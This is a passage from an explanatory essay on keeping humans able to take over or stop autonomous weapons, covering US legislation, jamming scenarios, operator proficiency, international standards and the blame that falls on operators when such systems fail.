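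Other senators introduced rival proposals within days, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put its own rules into the annual defence bill, which it finished drafting on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this draft mostly followed a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons but included substantial parts of Kelly's. The draft kept fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The association's summary mentions neither of Kelly's qualifications, but it is short and may well have left them out.

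The committee's bill then stalled. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 on a motion to move towards debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), stamped 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the House and Senate. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" but no section headed manual control. The fail-safe clause could still be in a later title. The previous year's law, for example, set up its steering committee on AI in section 1535, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* explains. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the compromise kept the clause, or on what terms.

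### Manual control under jamming

Kelly's clause treats degradation, jamming, spoofing and attack alike, but they leave a remote operator in very different positions:

| What goes wrong | What the operator still has | What manual control can do |
|---|---|---|
| The boat's radar fails | A link and a camera | She can steer by camera, if she notices in time |
| An enemy jams satellite navigation | A link, but no reliable position | She can steer by compass and landmarks, if she has kept that skill |
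| An enemy jams the control link | Nothing | Nothing until the link returns |
| An enemy sends false navigation signals | A link and a believable false position | She could correct the course, but has no reason to |
| An enemy gets into the boat's software | Perhaps a console that no longer works | It helps only if her commands bypass the affected software |

Manual control is most useful in the first two cases. It doesn't help when the control link is jammed, although a reader of the clause might most expect it to help then. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but they can't fly further than the cable reaches. A person aboard the vehicle also keeps control under jamming, but is in danger.

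Tests without jamming can therefore greatly overstate how often operators will take over successfully in combat. In a hypothetical system, operators with a working link take over successfully in 80% of failures. In combat, jamming causes 60% of failures, and in three-quarters of those it also cuts the control link. The operators then have no link in 45% of all failures, and their overall success rate drops to 44%, even though their skill is unchanged.

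Kelly's bill requires tests under jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications, but only as part of a review for weapons that can select and attack targets "without human supervision". A manufacturer might argue that a supervised weapon doesn't need the review, even though its safety depends on its link to the supervisor. The Pentagon's operational test office would carry out the reviews, and the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

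### No time budget and no pass mark

Kelly's bill goes further than the directive on operator skill. It would require regular assessments of how well operators identify targets, judge threats and carry out engagements manually. These are largely mental skills, which faded faster than physical ones in Arthur's meta-analysis, so it makes sense to test them. The bill would also require training without satellite navigation or reliable communications, and retraining after software updates. Such retraining would have helped an operator at Fort Campbell whose drones had changed their landing behaviour that morning.

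The bill sets no pass mark, no interval between assessments and no consequence for failing. The assessments would also check whether operators can do the mission by other means when the autonomy is unavailable, which is easier than taking over from it partway through. An operator who identifies tanks well when she works without the software from the start may still struggle if it fails during an engagement she has barely followed.

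Congress could not reasonably set one time limit for both an interceptor and a surveillance drone. Such limits belong in standards for each type of system, and Kelly's bill leaves room for them. It would give the test office 18 months to publish benchmarks, including some for how well people and machines perform together.

For the drone boat in the earlier calculation, such a benchmark could require 95% of operators to send a safe command within 29 seconds of an unannounced sensor failure. Another could require the boat to stop by itself if no command arrives. To show with 95% confidence that the operators meet the first benchmark, testers would need 59 trials in a row without a miss. That is a lot for one fleet, but testers could run them in a simulator in a few weeks.

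Someone would also have to be responsible for these standards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's draft recommended a similar command that would be responsible for joint training and doctrine.

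The bill's most useful provision for measuring takeovers may be its incident database. The services would have to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if the weapon never fired. The database would therefore include some of the mistakes that operators caught and accident investigations miss. The committee's draft also included a database covering near misses.

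### NATO, British and UN texts

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of governability, which requires that users be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive reproduces, are almost the same. Neither covers how quickly a person must do this. NATO's draft standard for drone control stations does set time limits, but for the station and not the operator.

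Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. British policy is therefore more permissive than Kelly's clause toward weapons that nobody can steer after launch.

At the UN, countries agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A group of government experts has since worked on a more detailed text, whose drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Just Security reports that the group was still debating definitions in 2025, and that the UN had not achieved its aim of a binding treaty by 2026.

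None of these texts sets a time budget or a proficiency standard. Much of the international debate concerns *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. It has no agreed definition, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*:

- *Tracking.* The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
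- *Tracing.* At least one person in the system's design or use understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A stop button alone satisfies neither condition. An operator who has a button but doesn't understand when the weapon will go wrong can't be the person the tracing condition requires. A weapon without a stop button could meet both conditions if a well-informed commander launched it within suitable limits.

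### Three answers to the problem of readiness

People who agree that humans should remain responsible still disagree about whether to depend on a takeover.

#### Require a person who can intervene

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) urged Congress to give service members final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The moral case is that a person should be able to refuse to kill when the situation differs from the plan. There is also a strong practical case, because people may know things that nobody programmed and, as Scharre argues, can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage.

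Even a slow intervention can help. Suppose a battery with 12 interceptors mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles and launches one interceptor every 20 seconds. An operator who takes 50 seconds from the first launch to understand the error and stop the battery is too late for the first three launches, but she prevents the other nine.

Supporters of certification can reply that this operator needs a working link and a correct understanding of the situation. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data and about four minutes, and still shot down an airliner. A legal requirement for human intervention could make a weapon less safe if its designers count on the operator and put less work into its fallback state. Those who want active operators would add that "able to intervene" usually describes the controls, so a console can meet that description even if its operator has not practised for a year.

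#### Certify the machine and set its limits in advance

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, who led the experiment on boredom during four-hour missions, argued that people debating human control pay too little attention to how badly humans decide under time pressure. She proposed certifying autonomous weapons only if rigorous tests show that they perform better than people would in similar circumstances.

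People would still make the important decisions, but in advance, when they have time to think. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt compares this to the instructions that patients write for their future medical care. A commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what a weapon may do in situations that are too fast, or too slow, for anyone to supervise well. A directive might confine a drone to one bay for 30 minutes, allow it to attack only boats of a certain type, and require it to return if it loses its link. Jamming the link can't remove these limits, though false navigation signals could lead the drone outside the bay. The F-16's crash-avoidance software, which has saved pilots who were unable to act, supports this approach.

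The best objection is that limits set in advance can themselves be wrong. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were set in advance, and a descending Tornado jet met them. Limits can also go out of date during a mission. In a Just Security example, a swarm is launched at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers each tank.

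Testing is also limited because, as with AI pilots, showing that dangerous errors are rare can take thousands of hours, and a major software update may invalidate much of that evidence. An enemy can also exploit a predictable fallback. For example, if every boat stops when it loses its link, an enemy can halt the fleet by jamming those links.

#### Keep the operator active

The remaining answer is to accept that operators will sometimes have to take over, and to keep them involved enough that they already understand the situation when the autonomy fails. An operator might choose the boats' goals, plot their positions or run one function by hand. This approach fits the experiments on manual periods and the theory of passive processing better than simply requiring human control does.

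Regular manual steering could also take up most of an operator's time with four boats, and an armed force that bought autonomous boats to reduce staffing may not accept that. A commander with a hundred robots could not do it at all, except by using plays that direct whole groups. Supporters of certification can also argue that keeping operators active doesn't help when the link is down or an engagement lasts half a second. Those who care most about the power to stop a weapon may worry that an operator absorbed in steering boat 2 won't notice boat 3 open fire.

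A designer can combine these answers, although they compete for money and attention. In the jamming example, operators alone prevented harm in 44% of failures. If a fallback state prevents harm in 70% of failures, and operators prevent it in 44% of the rest, the two together prevent harm in about 83%. This assumes that the fallback leaves the operators time to act and that the operators' failures are independent of the fallback's. Both assumptions are optimistic when an enemy is attacking the link.

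### The moral crumple zone

When a combined system like this fails, people may blame whoever was nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

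One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but a full explanation must also include the automation, which had given them little practice at such flying and then handed them control at a bad moment.

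The Patriot tactical director, whom an Army board wanted reprimanded for not aborting an unintended launch, fits the same pattern.

Laws that rely on a human fallback could make it more common for operators to be blamed for uses of force they had no chance to stop. Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility partly as the ability to intervene in or end the use of force, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility". If an operator had a stop button but only four seconds to use it, a commander could point to the button and hold her responsible. The bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions. Those records would show that she did not press the button, but they might not show that she had no chance to unless they also included what was on her display and when.

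The bill offers some protection against this. It would let operators report unreliable weapons or poor interfaces without fear of reprisal, and it would model the incident database on aviation safety reporting, which aims more to find causes than to assign blame.

Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea. The pilot at Nogales, for example, skipped a checklist step that would have kept the engine running. But the agency had tolerated repeated console lockups, so the pilot deserved only part of the blame.

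Testing other qualified operators on a replay of the same events, as researchers could do with the Tornado's track, would make the division of blame less arbitrary. If most of them also fail, a replacement would probably have made the same mistake, so punishing the original operator will not prevent the next accident.
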